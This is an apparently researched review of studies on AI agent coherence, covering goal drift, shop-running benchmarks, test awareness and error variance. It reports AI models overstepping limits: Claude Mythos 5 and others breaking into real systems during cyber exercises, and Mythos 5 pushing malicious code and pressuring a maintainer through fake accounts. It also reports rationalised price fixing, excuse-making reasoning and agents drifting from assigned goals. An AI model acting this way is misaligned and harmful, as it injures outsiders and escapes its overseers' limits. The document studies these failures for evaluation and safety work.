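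The four models dated from 2024. When the instructions only stated the goal, scores after 30 steps ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the more capable models, drifted furthest from the profit goal. When the researchers added that profit was the "one and only goal" and that the agent should ignore emissions, the drift nearly disappeared. Some of the drift was therefore probably a matter of interpretation, since a fund manager told to make money may reasonably assume that the clients' other wishes count too unless told otherwise.

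In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily, notice when the fund reached a certain size, then return to cutting emissions. Arike and colleagues added a second score for inaction, which measures how much of the final portfolio is still in stocks that serve the temporary goal, compared with the baseline. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a temporary phase of just 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, though it sometimes failed to sell a few old ones. Agents generally drifted more through inaction than through action.

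When the researchers added pressure and asked the agents to state their goals at the end, GPT-4o mini named a goal close to the temporary one in most runs. Its stated goals were still consistent with its actions, but both departed from its instructions.

To find the cause, the researchers replaced the whole temporary phase with one long message that repeated a single token. Most drift scores fell sharply, so distance from the original instruction can't explain much of the drift. When they restored the phase but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of random replies. This suggests that agents imitate their own past output. Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations with the original drift were not statistically significant. The scores are also doubtful because an agent that copies gibberish can't use its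 trading tools and so gets the maximum drift score without adopting another goal.

### Taking over a drifting agent's work

Newer models do much better in the same simulation, according to Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*. They scored what the agent holds at each step:

GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M) / T

A is the amount invested in stocks that match the goal, M is the amount in stocks that don't, and T is the total budget. An agent with $80 million in matching stocks and $20 million in non-matching stocks scores 0.2, and it can return to 0 by selling the non-matching ones. With the explicit instructions, all the newer models stayed at or near 0 through 30 steps of pressure, while GPT-4o-mini drifted.

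The researchers then gave each newer model the transcript of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and let it continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly kept drifting. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

Three further tests produced different rankings. The first used a transcript in which GPT-4o-mini had pursued a temporary goal for 32 steps and then failed to switch back properly. In the second, the researchers rewrote the opening instructions after 15 steps to give the model the opposite goal. In the third, a user's message contradicted the opening instructions from the start.

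| Model | Recovers from the pressured transcript | Recovers from the 32-step transcript | Adopts a reversed goal | Follows the opening instructions over the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Always |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | Not reliably | Yes | Always |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | Partly | Not reliably | Yes | Rarely |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | Not reliably | Yes | Rarely |
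| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | Partly | Not reliably | Usually | More often than without reasoning |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not reliably | Not reliably | No | Rarely |
| Qwen3-235B | No | Not reliably | No | Third most often |

Obeying the opening instructions doesn't predict resistance to drift. Qwen3-235B ranked third on obedience but was among the worst at recovering, while Gemini 2.5 Flash usually followed the user but had no trouble with a reversed goal. Following a user's latest request over an older instruction isn't necessarily incoherent, because the model may be applying a consistent rule about whom to obey.

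Many of the failures after the 32-step transcript were also milder than a change of goal. The models put each quarter's new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions said to use the whole budget, including existing holdings. When they left that requirement out of the instructions for the pressured transcript, GPT-5-mini no longer recovered fully. So some agents followed the goal in new decisions but didn't correct past mistakes, especially when the instructions didn't tell them to.

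The experiment had only ten runs per condition, and the pressured takeover used a single transcript. Still, the setup resembles a common way to save money, in which a cheap model does the routine steps and a stronger one takes over when something goes wrong. A stronger model that keeps its goal perfectly when working alone may still continue the cheap model's mistakes.

### Insured patients first

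Menon and colleagues also built a simulated emergency room, where the agent's assigned goal is to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Pressure comes from administrators' messages and from patient deaths, with each critical patient having a 20% chance of dying at every step. The drift score is the share of pairs, each with one insured and one uninsured patient, that are in the wrong order. If two uninsured patients are ahead of two insured ones, all four pairs are wrong and the score is 1.

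Recent models mostly held to the goal for 45 steps, except for the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also recovered from GPT-4o-mini's transcripts much better than they did in the trading simulation. After a pressured transcript, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably. Menon and colleagues think the main reason is that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. The agent can also correct the whole queue in one step, whereas a fund manager has to find and sell old purchases.

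The test also shows that a lower drift score is not always better. An agent that treats the dying first gets a high score, even though most people would prefer its conduct. Sonnet's drift could come from a conflict between the assigned goal and the values of its assistant character, and the researchers mention such biases as a possible factor. This kind of failure does not depend on the length of the run, so a tester could check for it by seeing whether the agent resists the goal from the first step.

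### The breakdowns of 2025

The trading tests give the agent only two goals. Running a shop involves many small jobs, and an agent can lose track of its goal without adopting a competing one. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave models $500, a vending machine with a $2 daily fee and up to 2,000 messages. The agents had to find suppliers by email, stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Each model had five runs, and one person played for five hours as a comparison.

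| Operator | Average net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the human participant on average, but in its worst run it sold nothing. Many failures began when an agent tried to stock the vending machine on the morning of a scheduled delivery, before the goods had arrived. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but in that worst run Sonnet concluded that the system had failed, declared the business closed, and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier legal threats with deadlines that shrank to one second. In its worst run, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages describing its commands in prose instead of issuing them.

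These runs look like the agent with a recovery rate near zero. In a rare exception, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that its business had failed and did nothing useful for hundreds of messages. It then began writing about itself as a character in a story, and the character noticed the date on a delivery email. After that, the agent restocked the machine and made some sales.

Running out of memory does not seem to explain why the agents' sales stopped. The program showed each agent only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, plus any notes it chose to look up. But Sonnet's sales stopped on average 51 days after this window filled, and Haiku's stopped 24 days before. Across nine models, the correlation between the date the window filled and the date sales stopped was only 0.167. GPT-4o mini also did worse with a larger window than with a smaller one. The correlation is based on only nine averages, however,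 and would miss damage from information that dropped out of the window weeks after it filled. The transcripts are better evidence, because they show the agents misreading a delivery date that was still in the window.

Financial pressure wasn't the main problem either. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee, GPT-4o mini sold no more than before and seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day.

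### A full year in the shop

Andon Labs, which ran the original test, also runs a harder, year-long version called Vending-Bench 2. Agents still start with $500, but unsold stock no longer counts towards the score. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and customers can demand refunds. Agents also get better tools for notes and reminders, so their scores aren't comparable with the 2025 scores on the original test.

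GPT-6 Astra led the September 2026 table with an average of $15,514.70. By mid-November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken it with $16,484.21, as 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reported. These are some of the averages in round figures, with the November ones marked:

| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (November) | $16,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
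| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,400 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 |

Andon Labs writes that the top models use their tools at a steady rate all year, "with no signs of performance degradation". This is close to a claim that the best models no longer struggle with long-term coherence, at least in this shop. The company also writes that frontier models in general manage the task "with varying degrees of success". For other work, Latent.Space (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, described the model as staying coherent over billions of tokens in one thread of engineering tasks, based on early users' testimony rather than measurement.

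Steady agents still make mistakes. Andon Labs notes that models misremember prices "all the time", but these slips no longer send the best agents off on a tangent for the rest of the year. Better recovery may therefore explain as much of the progress as fewer errors do. (Whether longer reasoning makes the remaining errors more random is a separate question.)

The balance also depends heavily on bargaining. According to Andon Labs, the other trait the top models share is that they find goods at low prices. Fable 5.2 came twelfth in November, and 新智元 reports that it placed small orders, missed wholesale discounts and overpaid by about 40%. It also suspected that the shop was a test. Its poor buying and weak memory probably both lowered its score, but a table of final balances can't show how much each contributed.

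### Lost coherence or poor judgement

*AutoVend* (2026), another shop benchmark, argues that final totals reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) scores six capabilities as well as an online shop's final assets, and none of the 18 models tested was strong on all seven measures.

A direct way to test the two explanations would be to save the state of a struggling shop on day 300 and give it to a fresh copy of the same model, with the figures but without the transcript. If the copy does much better, the long history was the problem, but if it makes the same poor choices, the model lacks business sense. Two benchmarks from 2026 offer less direct evidence.

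*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) simulated a year of running an online store, using 98,843 real products from a Chinese wholesale site. Eight models each ran the store in two setups, a minimal one called ReAct and a fuller one called Hermes with extra tools for planning, memory and writing code. Three people with no experience of online selling did the same job. The activity figure below is the share of half-day decision periods in which the operator did anything, measured over the operator's least active 30 days.

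| Operator | Final net assets (thousand yuan) | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| People | 217.6 | 100% |
| Qwen3.7-Max, Hermes | 59.5 | 22.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Hermes | 52.9 | 66.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ReAct | 40.9 | 99.4% |
| Simple fixed rules | 24.5 | 100% |
| Qwen3.7-Max, ReAct | 20.7 | 11.1% |

The best combination of model and setup reached only 27.3% of the human average, and six of the 16 combinations did worse than the fixed rules. Shi and colleagues attribute part of the gap to lost coherence, and some runs clearly support that. Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that its store couldn't recover, then did nothing in 355 of the remaining 523 decision periods. On day 282, Qwen3.7-Max misremembered the simulation as ending on day 285, so it stopped filling empty places in its store. It corrected the mistake only after day 285 had passed.

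But staying active did not guarantee high earnings. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed almost fully active in the minimal setup and earned less than a fifth of what people did. Qwen3.7-Max earned the most of any model despite long quiet spells. The people also moved into more expensive products as their cash grew, while several models kept to the same price range. That difference looks more like a gap in business judgement than a result of inactivity.

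Some runs are coherent in one sense but not in another. In one, Claude Opus 4.8 came to believe that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest, so it cut its range from 47 products to three. The belief was false, because each product had its own demand, and the agent never tested it. Shi and colleagues count this as a failure of coherence, since the agent didn't revise its policy as evidence came in. But the agent was coherent in the narrower sense that its choices fit together, since it acted consistently on its belief.

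The evidence for weak judgement is stronger in a simulated software company. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave 16 models $1 million each to run the company for 500 days, with three runs per model. The company went bankrupt in 25 of the 48 runs. Only three models finished any run with more money than they started with. In their best runs, Claude Fable 5 made $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 made $2.4 million. A fixed set of rules that used no language model made $15.8 million.

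That comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the researchers searched through many versions of the rules and reported the best one. An agent has to learn how the market works while its money runs down. The rules do show that a profitable plan existed that needed hardly any adaptation. (In *CEO Arena* (2026), where companies compete with one another, a fixed set of rules came fourth, ahead of most of the models.)

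When Chen and colleagues shortened the simulation to 50 days, every model they tested still lost money. Some of the losses may have been investments that had no time to pay off, because costs come before revenue in this business. But the models knew the deadline and had been told to maximise their cash by then, so they should have spent less. Removing the competitors from the full-length simulation made it much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6, even though the run was just as long. The weaker models also forecast their cash poorly in the first four weeks, before a long history could have confused them.

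Some runs still went badly as they got longer. GPT-5.5 had $6.6 million partway through one run and finished its best completed run with $33,000. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in both of its other runs, so its $11.3 million result is a poor guide to what a customer could expect. The software around the model also affected the results. The researchers first tried existing agent programs, which handled long histories unreliably, so they cleared each agent's history every simulated week and kept only its instructions and a file of its own notes. An agent could therefore keep a plan for 500 days only if it wrote the plan down well. Neither benchmark tested GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Carbon, the two models that now do best in the vending-machine shop.

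## Whether behaviour in a simulation carries over to real settings

An agent that runs a simulated shop steadily for a year might run a real one differently, because it may have noticed that the first was simulated. Someone can bankrupt a friend at Monopoly and be a considerate business partner without being inconsistent, because nobody loses real money in the game. A model is coherent here if its actions fit its judgement of whether its setting is real and who could get hurt.

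Test awareness, a model's suspicion or knowledge that it is being evaluated, can distort results in either direction. The model may treat the people in a test worse than it would treat real people if it thinks they are fictional, or better if it suspects someone is grading its morals.

### Changing only what looks real

The most direct experiment is to save a run just before an important decision, change only the signs of whether the setting is real, and let the model continue. Suppose finishing the task is worth V to the model, the next step would do harm H if the target is real, and the model believes the target is real with probability q. Going ahead makes sense only if V > qH, or q < V/H. If the harm counts a hundred times as much as the task, the model should stop once q reaches 1%, so it should stop even if it sincerely believes the target is 95% likely to be fake.

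The possible explanations of a model's conduct predict different results:

| Explanation | Harmful actions when the setting looks more real | Answers to direct questions |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play: the model sincerely takes the target for part of the game | Fall | Change along with the actions |
| Test awareness: the model behaves well because it suspects a test | Rise | Mention a test less often |
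| Recklessness: the model gives little weight to harm | Stay the same | May admit the risk or dismiss it |
| Split between judgement and action | Stay the same | Call the action harmful |

The last two explanations predict the same actions, so the tester also has to check whether the model thought about harm before it acted.

### A shopkeeper that remembered the paper

Claude Fable 5.2 suspected that its simulated shop was a test and recognised the benchmark as Vending-Bench 2. According to 新智元, which summarises a post by Andon Labs, the model recalled from the benchmark's paper that every product has a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It suspected a trap when a supplier went out of business, thought customer complaints were test questions, and doubted that its trading partners were real.

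Some of these suspicions were right, since suppliers in the simulation do cheat. But Andon Labs based features like this on its experience with real vending machines, and a sensible buyer would watch for them in a real shop too. Wariness alone therefore doesn't show that Fable 5.2 was treating the shop as a game.

The model's caution was expensive, though, because placing small orders was part of the reason it overpaid by 40%. Suppose small orders always arrive, but some suppliers take the money for large orders and deliver nothing. Paying the extra 40% is then worthwhile only if more than 29% of large orders never arrive (1 − 1/1.4). This threshold is the same for a real shop and a simulated one.

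If anything, recognising the test should have made the agent bolder. Its instructions stated that only the final balance counted, and a simulated bankruptcy hurts nobody. It could also have changed a few prices to estimate the elasticities it remembered. Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to caution. A tester could estimate how much by disguising the shop with new products, a new city and a different demand rule, then checking whether the agent places larger orders.

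### Fifteen real businesses

Another approach is to give agents real businesses. Anthropic tried this in 2025 with a small shop in its office, to see how results from the vending simulation carried over to the physical world. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, from December 2026, three frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google came up with 15 businesses and ran them for 77 hours, competing to make the most profit. All 15 businesses lost money, between $18 and $503 each. They made 12 sales in total, and ten of the businesses sold nothing.

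This is weak evidence about coherence, because 77 hours is just over three days and a new business usually has costs before it has customers. A shop that averages one order a week would get no orders in 77 hours about 63% of the time. Of fifteen such shops, nine or ten would typically make no sales, which is close to the actual result.

Judging agents by profit over so short a period also rewards doing nothing. Exhibit Volume sold nothing and had the smallest loss, while Same Day Funeral Programs made two sales and had the largest loss. An agent that spent no money would have beaten both. The totals don't show whether any agent kept to a plan, and the breakdowns in simulated shops often took much longer than three days to develop.

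The best models make large profits in the vending simulation, but the contrast with these agents doesn't prove that the models' skill fails to carry over. The simulated machine comes with a location and passing customers, whereas these agents had to find a business idea and attract buyers. A fairer comparison would run the same business with real customers and with simulated ones.

### Real systems mistaken for simulated ones

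Better evidence comes from four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In July 2026, Anthropic explained the first three incidents mainly as operational failures, in which the models believed that their targets were part of the exercise. It withdrew that explanation in September, when it published an assessment of all four. It now blames biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify its actions, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish the task.

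The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic showed the results of its actions one at a time to separate copies of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly drew that conclusion after 1% of its actions. It described the results as part of the simulation after 72% and didn't address the question after 27%.

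The comparison is somewhat unfair to Mythos 5, because the copies had to answer the question and hadn't read the prompt describing a simulation. A strong initial belief can reasonably survive some contrary evidence. But suppose a model starts with odds of 999 to 1 that its setting is simulated, and each result it sees is twice as likely in a real setting as in a simulated one. Ten independent results would bring the odds to about even, and twenty would make a real setting about a thousand times as likely as a simulated one. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions. It could have kept its belief by assuming the simulation was complete enough to match the real internet, but it never tested that idea systematically.

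Mythos 5 also became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems as it moved from planning to acting. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model about this possibility. Soon after committing to its plan, the model acknowledged it in as many as 88% of its answers, but by the time it carried out the plan, it almost never did.

Anthropic then replayed parts of the transcript with different evidence about whether the internet was real. At one decision point, stronger evidence raised the share of runs in which Mythos 5 wrote that the internet might be real from about 11% to 88%, yet the model went ahead about 45% of the time with either the weaker or the stronger evidence. When a single line stated outright that the target was on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated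 way to do the same thing. Role-play can explain why the outright statement worked, but a model that sincerely believed it was role-playing should also have become more careful as the chance of a real target rose.

A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when three turns of the model's own activity came in between. This resembles the behaviour of the trading agents that drifted from their goals by imitating their own past output.

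The other models in the assessment failed differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. It became much less likely to proceed when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An unreleased research model reasoned for about 50,000 tokens about whether its environment was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. The model later recognised a real company and stopped, but in replays from that point it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

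### Telling a model that its target is a person

In a separate incident in July 2026, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. This happened during a hacking test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, with internet access on and safeguards off. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs.

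Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the case from just before the attack. They gave the model a summary of its earlier work, with up to 16 added pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Another AI system simulated the responses to the model's actions, so nothing reached the real internet. In separate runs, the researchers asked the model directly whether continuing would harm a real person.

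With about four additions, Mythos 5 called the attack harmful and outside its task more often than not, but its attack rate didn't fall. With 16 additions, it continued in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25. So the model could stop, but an order influenced it far more than information that someone would get hurt.

This result seems to conflict with Anthropic's replay, in which one outright statement stopped Mythos 5 from continuing by its original route. Timing may explain the difference. Anthropic placed the statement in the latest output before the decision, while Järviniemi and colleagues placed their facts in an opening summary and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. If a reminder loses much of its effect within three turns, facts in a summary probably do too. The incidents also differed in other ways,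 so this is only a plausible explanation.

Mythos 5 was one of six models, out of seven tested, that often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, a clear gap between judgement and action remained in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Part of the gap may therefore come from the question about harm, which may lead a model to consider something it would otherwise ignore. The replays also began in the middle of a plan, so they measure how hard a model is to stop rather than how often it starts.

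### Better behaviour or a recognised test

To see how common the behaviour is, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 fresh simulated scenarios. These are the shares of runs in which a model attempted the final step of an attack on an outsider:

| Model | Attempted the final step |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
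| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Several of these figures are hard to interpret because models may act differently when they suspect a test. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. It might be more careful with real people, though its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that the exercise might be a test of its alignment (whether it acts as intended). The newer Claude models raised that possibility much more often and attacked much less.

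XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports differing views on why the newer models were more careful. Anthropic suggests that improved training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the models recognised the test. Mythos 5 attacked in 60% of runs and Opus 5 in 1%. If Opus 5 would attack as often as Mythos 5 when it suspected nothing, and never when it suspected a test, it would have to suspect a test in about 98% of runs to produce that difference. A tester can compare that figure with how often the model's written reasoning mentions a test, although the model might suspect one without writing so. Some separate evidence supports the training explanation. When Anthropic added more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning, biased reasoning fell on a test it had kept out of training.

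The rates also vary between simulations. In Anthropic's reconstruction of its Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took similar actions about 30% of the time. Järviniemi and colleagues found rates of 1% or less for the two newer models. The two simulations test similar misconduct, but their rates for these newer models differ by a factor of thirty or more, so neither gives a reliable rate for real work. Comparisons between models may carry over better than the percentages do, since Mythos 5 was the worst of these models in both simulations.

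### Recklessness and excuses

The models' reasoning suggests that Mythos 5's behaviour was mainly due to recklessness, and that biased judgement helped it to continue. In the British replays, models explicitly considered harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. In the 100 new scenarios, when Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, they mostly cited practical obstacles, so GPT-5.5's score of 0% is poor evidence of restraint.

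When Mythos 5 did judge the situation, its judgement often changed to fit what it was doing. In one exchange, it estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When asked why it was proceeding anyway, it lowered the estimate to 1–2% or less. Under the earlier rule, a 5% chance would justify going ahead only if the harm mattered less than twenty times as much as finishing the task. When Anthropic asked this question in cases where the model had admitted some possibility of harm, the model withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time.

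The model's justifications in the British case were also one-sided. It inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Human programmers who use such assistants have the same file. If the file is equally likely whether the maintainer is a human or an AI, finding it shouldn't change the model's belief. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid justification, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

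If a model's judgement were simply disconnected from its actions, the judgement would stay intact, as when a model makes a good forecast in a game and then ignores it. Mythos 5's judgement did not hold up under questioning, which fits biased reasoning better. Neither organisation could establish how training produced this. Having no way to give up may also contribute. When Anthropic gave its unreleased research model a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, the model used it every time within four turns of losing its original target.

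Andon Labs found that models also rationalise bad behaviour in simulated shops. Anthropic gives the example of Claude Fable 5, which justified fixing prices after describing the practice as unethical. A habit of finding excuses could carry over to real work even if the particular excuse changes.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. According to TechFeed, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs said nobody has established that models can tell a benchmark from reality the way people can tell a video game from life. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic showed signs that the model thought it was in a simulation. Those models were doing real work, so a model that is careless with people it believes are fictional could have harmed real people.

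## Whether stronger models' remaining errors are systematic or random

Coherence here describes only a model's errors, which are coherent if the model makes the same ones on every attempt. Claude Mythos 5 continued its attack in replay after replay, while an agent that misreads a delivery date may read it correctly on the next try. An error that repeats suggests a wrong belief or an unwanted goal, but one that comes and goes looks more like an accident, and rerunning the task may be enough to fix it.

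### The hot mess conjecture

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, and called this the hot mess theory of intelligence. The theory challenges the common worry that a superintelligent machine would pursue a slightly wrong goal so relentlessly that it destroyed everything in its way. Such a machine would have to be far more coherent than any person. People are apparently the smartest animals, yet they change their goals and undermine their own plans.

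To test the idea, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists, most with experience in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four listed 60 entities, including AI models, animals, well-known people and institutions. Five people then ranked the list by intelligence and six ranked it by coherence, which the instructions described partly as how well one fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour. Nobody ranked both or knew the hypothesis. Among living things, organisations and AI models alike, the entities that ranked higher on intelligence ranked lower on coherence. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have interpreted coherence differently.

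In comments on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, readers on the forum LessWrong raised several objections. One is that raters may have confused coherence with simplicity. An oak tree in a box won't pull a lever that dispenses water, however dry it gets, but it seems coherent because its behaviour is easy to describe. Another is that the selection of organisations would by itself produce a negative correlation between cleverness and coordination, because an institution can become well known for either trait, and those with neither rarely make such a list.

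The most important objection is that coherence may not matter much for danger. People can kill amoebas with bleach even though amoebas behave more consistently than people do. Similarly, *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* argues that the US Congress, which the raters placed among the least coherent organisations, would still be dangerous if it had the power to achieve almost anything. Sohl-Dickstein had allowed for this by treating an agent's effectiveness as roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. If capability grows tenfold while that share halves, the agent becomes five times as effective.

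### Bias and variance

A kitchen scale that always reads 20 grams too high is biased, while one whose readings scatter around the true weight has variance. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper that Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, apply this distinction to language models. They run a model many times on a task with a known target and split its average error into two parts:

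ERROR = BIAS² + VARIANCE

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the target. Variance is the average squared distance between individual results and that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

ERROR-INCOHERENCE = VARIANCE / ERROR

Suppose an agent in a simulated shop restocks on time with probability m. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the target is 1 and the average result is m. The squared bias is (1 − m)² and the variance is m(1 − m). They add up to 1 − m, the failure rate. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by this total, so on a single task it equals m, the agent's success rate.

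| Success rate (m) | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The agent that succeeds 99% of the time is the most dependable of the four, yet it has the highest error-incoherence. The last column shows a measure from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) that avoids this problem because it doesn't divide by the error. It equals (2m − 1)², or one minus four times the variance. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

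For a set of tasks, Hägele and colleagues add up the variances and divide by the sum of the errors. Models with the same success rate can therefore get different scores. A model that always solves one half of the tasks and never solves the other scores 0 because it has no variance, while a model that solves every task half the time scores 0.5 because it has a variance of 0.25 and an error of 0.5 on each. For pass-or-fail tasks, the score is the chance that a new attempt would succeed at a task if a tester chose the task by picking one of the model's failures at random.

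### Thirty attempts at every question

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family, all reasoning models released in the first half of 2025. They collected at least 30 attempts per question on most tasks.

| Task | What the model does | Target |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU | Answers multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge | The correct option |
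| SWE-bench | Repairs a reported fault in real software | Code that passes every test |
| Model-written evaluations | Says how it would respond to being shut down or retrained, for example | The answer labelled as safe |

On GPQA and MMLU, the 30 attempts used ten different sets of example questions in the prompt, with three attempts per set. Their variance therefore reflects both random sampling and sensitivity to the prompt.

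When Hägele and colleagues grouped questions by how long a model reasoned about them, error-incoherence rose with length in every setting. On SWE-bench, it rose with the number of actions. The trend was almost identical for Qwen3 models of every size, though the larger ones made fewer errors. Safety questions without answer options had no single target from which to measure bias, so the researchers converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They found that replies to the same question were generally more spread out when the model reasoned longer. On one multiple-choice question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers on almost every attempt, but the researchers chose this example because it was one of the most variable.

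### Does long reasoning cause random errors?

Models reason longer about harder questions, so reasoning length may only reflect difficulty. To check this, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question at the median length and calculated error-incoherence for each half. Error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half, and the same happened on SWE-bench when they split attempts by the number of actions. Average accuracy was about the same in both halves, so the higher error-incoherence isn't just the result of a higher success rate.

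This rules out differences in difficulty between questions, but two other explanations remain. On a given question, a short argument may plausibly lead to only one or two of the options, while a long one could lead to any of them. The spread would then come from the question rather than the model. An attempt may also run long because it has already gone wrong. A model that gets a contradictory result has to try something else, and different attempts may then reach different answers.

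Making a model reason more is a better test of whether long reasoning causes random errors. When the researchers raised the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model think for longer, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. If length by itself made errors random, error-incoherence should have risen. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a larger budget helps models backtrack and correct themselves, though companies don't publish how the setting works. Unusually long reasoning therefore looks more like a symptom of trouble than its cause. An operator could still use it as a warning sign and rerun an agent's decision whenever it takes much longer than usual.

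### Larger models on easy and hard questions

To study the effect of model size, the researchers used Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters and grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. As models grew, error-incoherence fell on the easy groups but held steady or rose on the hardest group, where the results were noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell more slowly on hard questions. Google's open Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, while Llama 3's error-incoherence did not rise on the hardest MMLU questions.

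The two trends could be stages of one process. A small model may never solve a hard question, a medium one may solve it sometimes, and a large one may solve it every time. In the middle stage, failures become less predictable, which raises the score. Once a model always solves a question, that question adds no error, and the questions that still add error are mostly ones the model gets wrong every time. Some of those may have wrong answer keys, which would make a correct model look systematically wrong, though the paper assumes that no answer keys are wrong. If this account is right, today's hard questions will behave like the easy ones as models improve. Nobody has tested that prediction directly.

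Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a more specific problem in the comparison of model sizes. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a logarithmic version of the formula. When each attempt is a single letter, this version treats the model's most common answer as its average answer. If that answer is correct, the measured bias is zero and every error counts as variance. Graham and colleagues showed this by scoring invented sets of nine attempts with Hägele and colleagues' own code. The last column shows the squared-error results for the same attempts.

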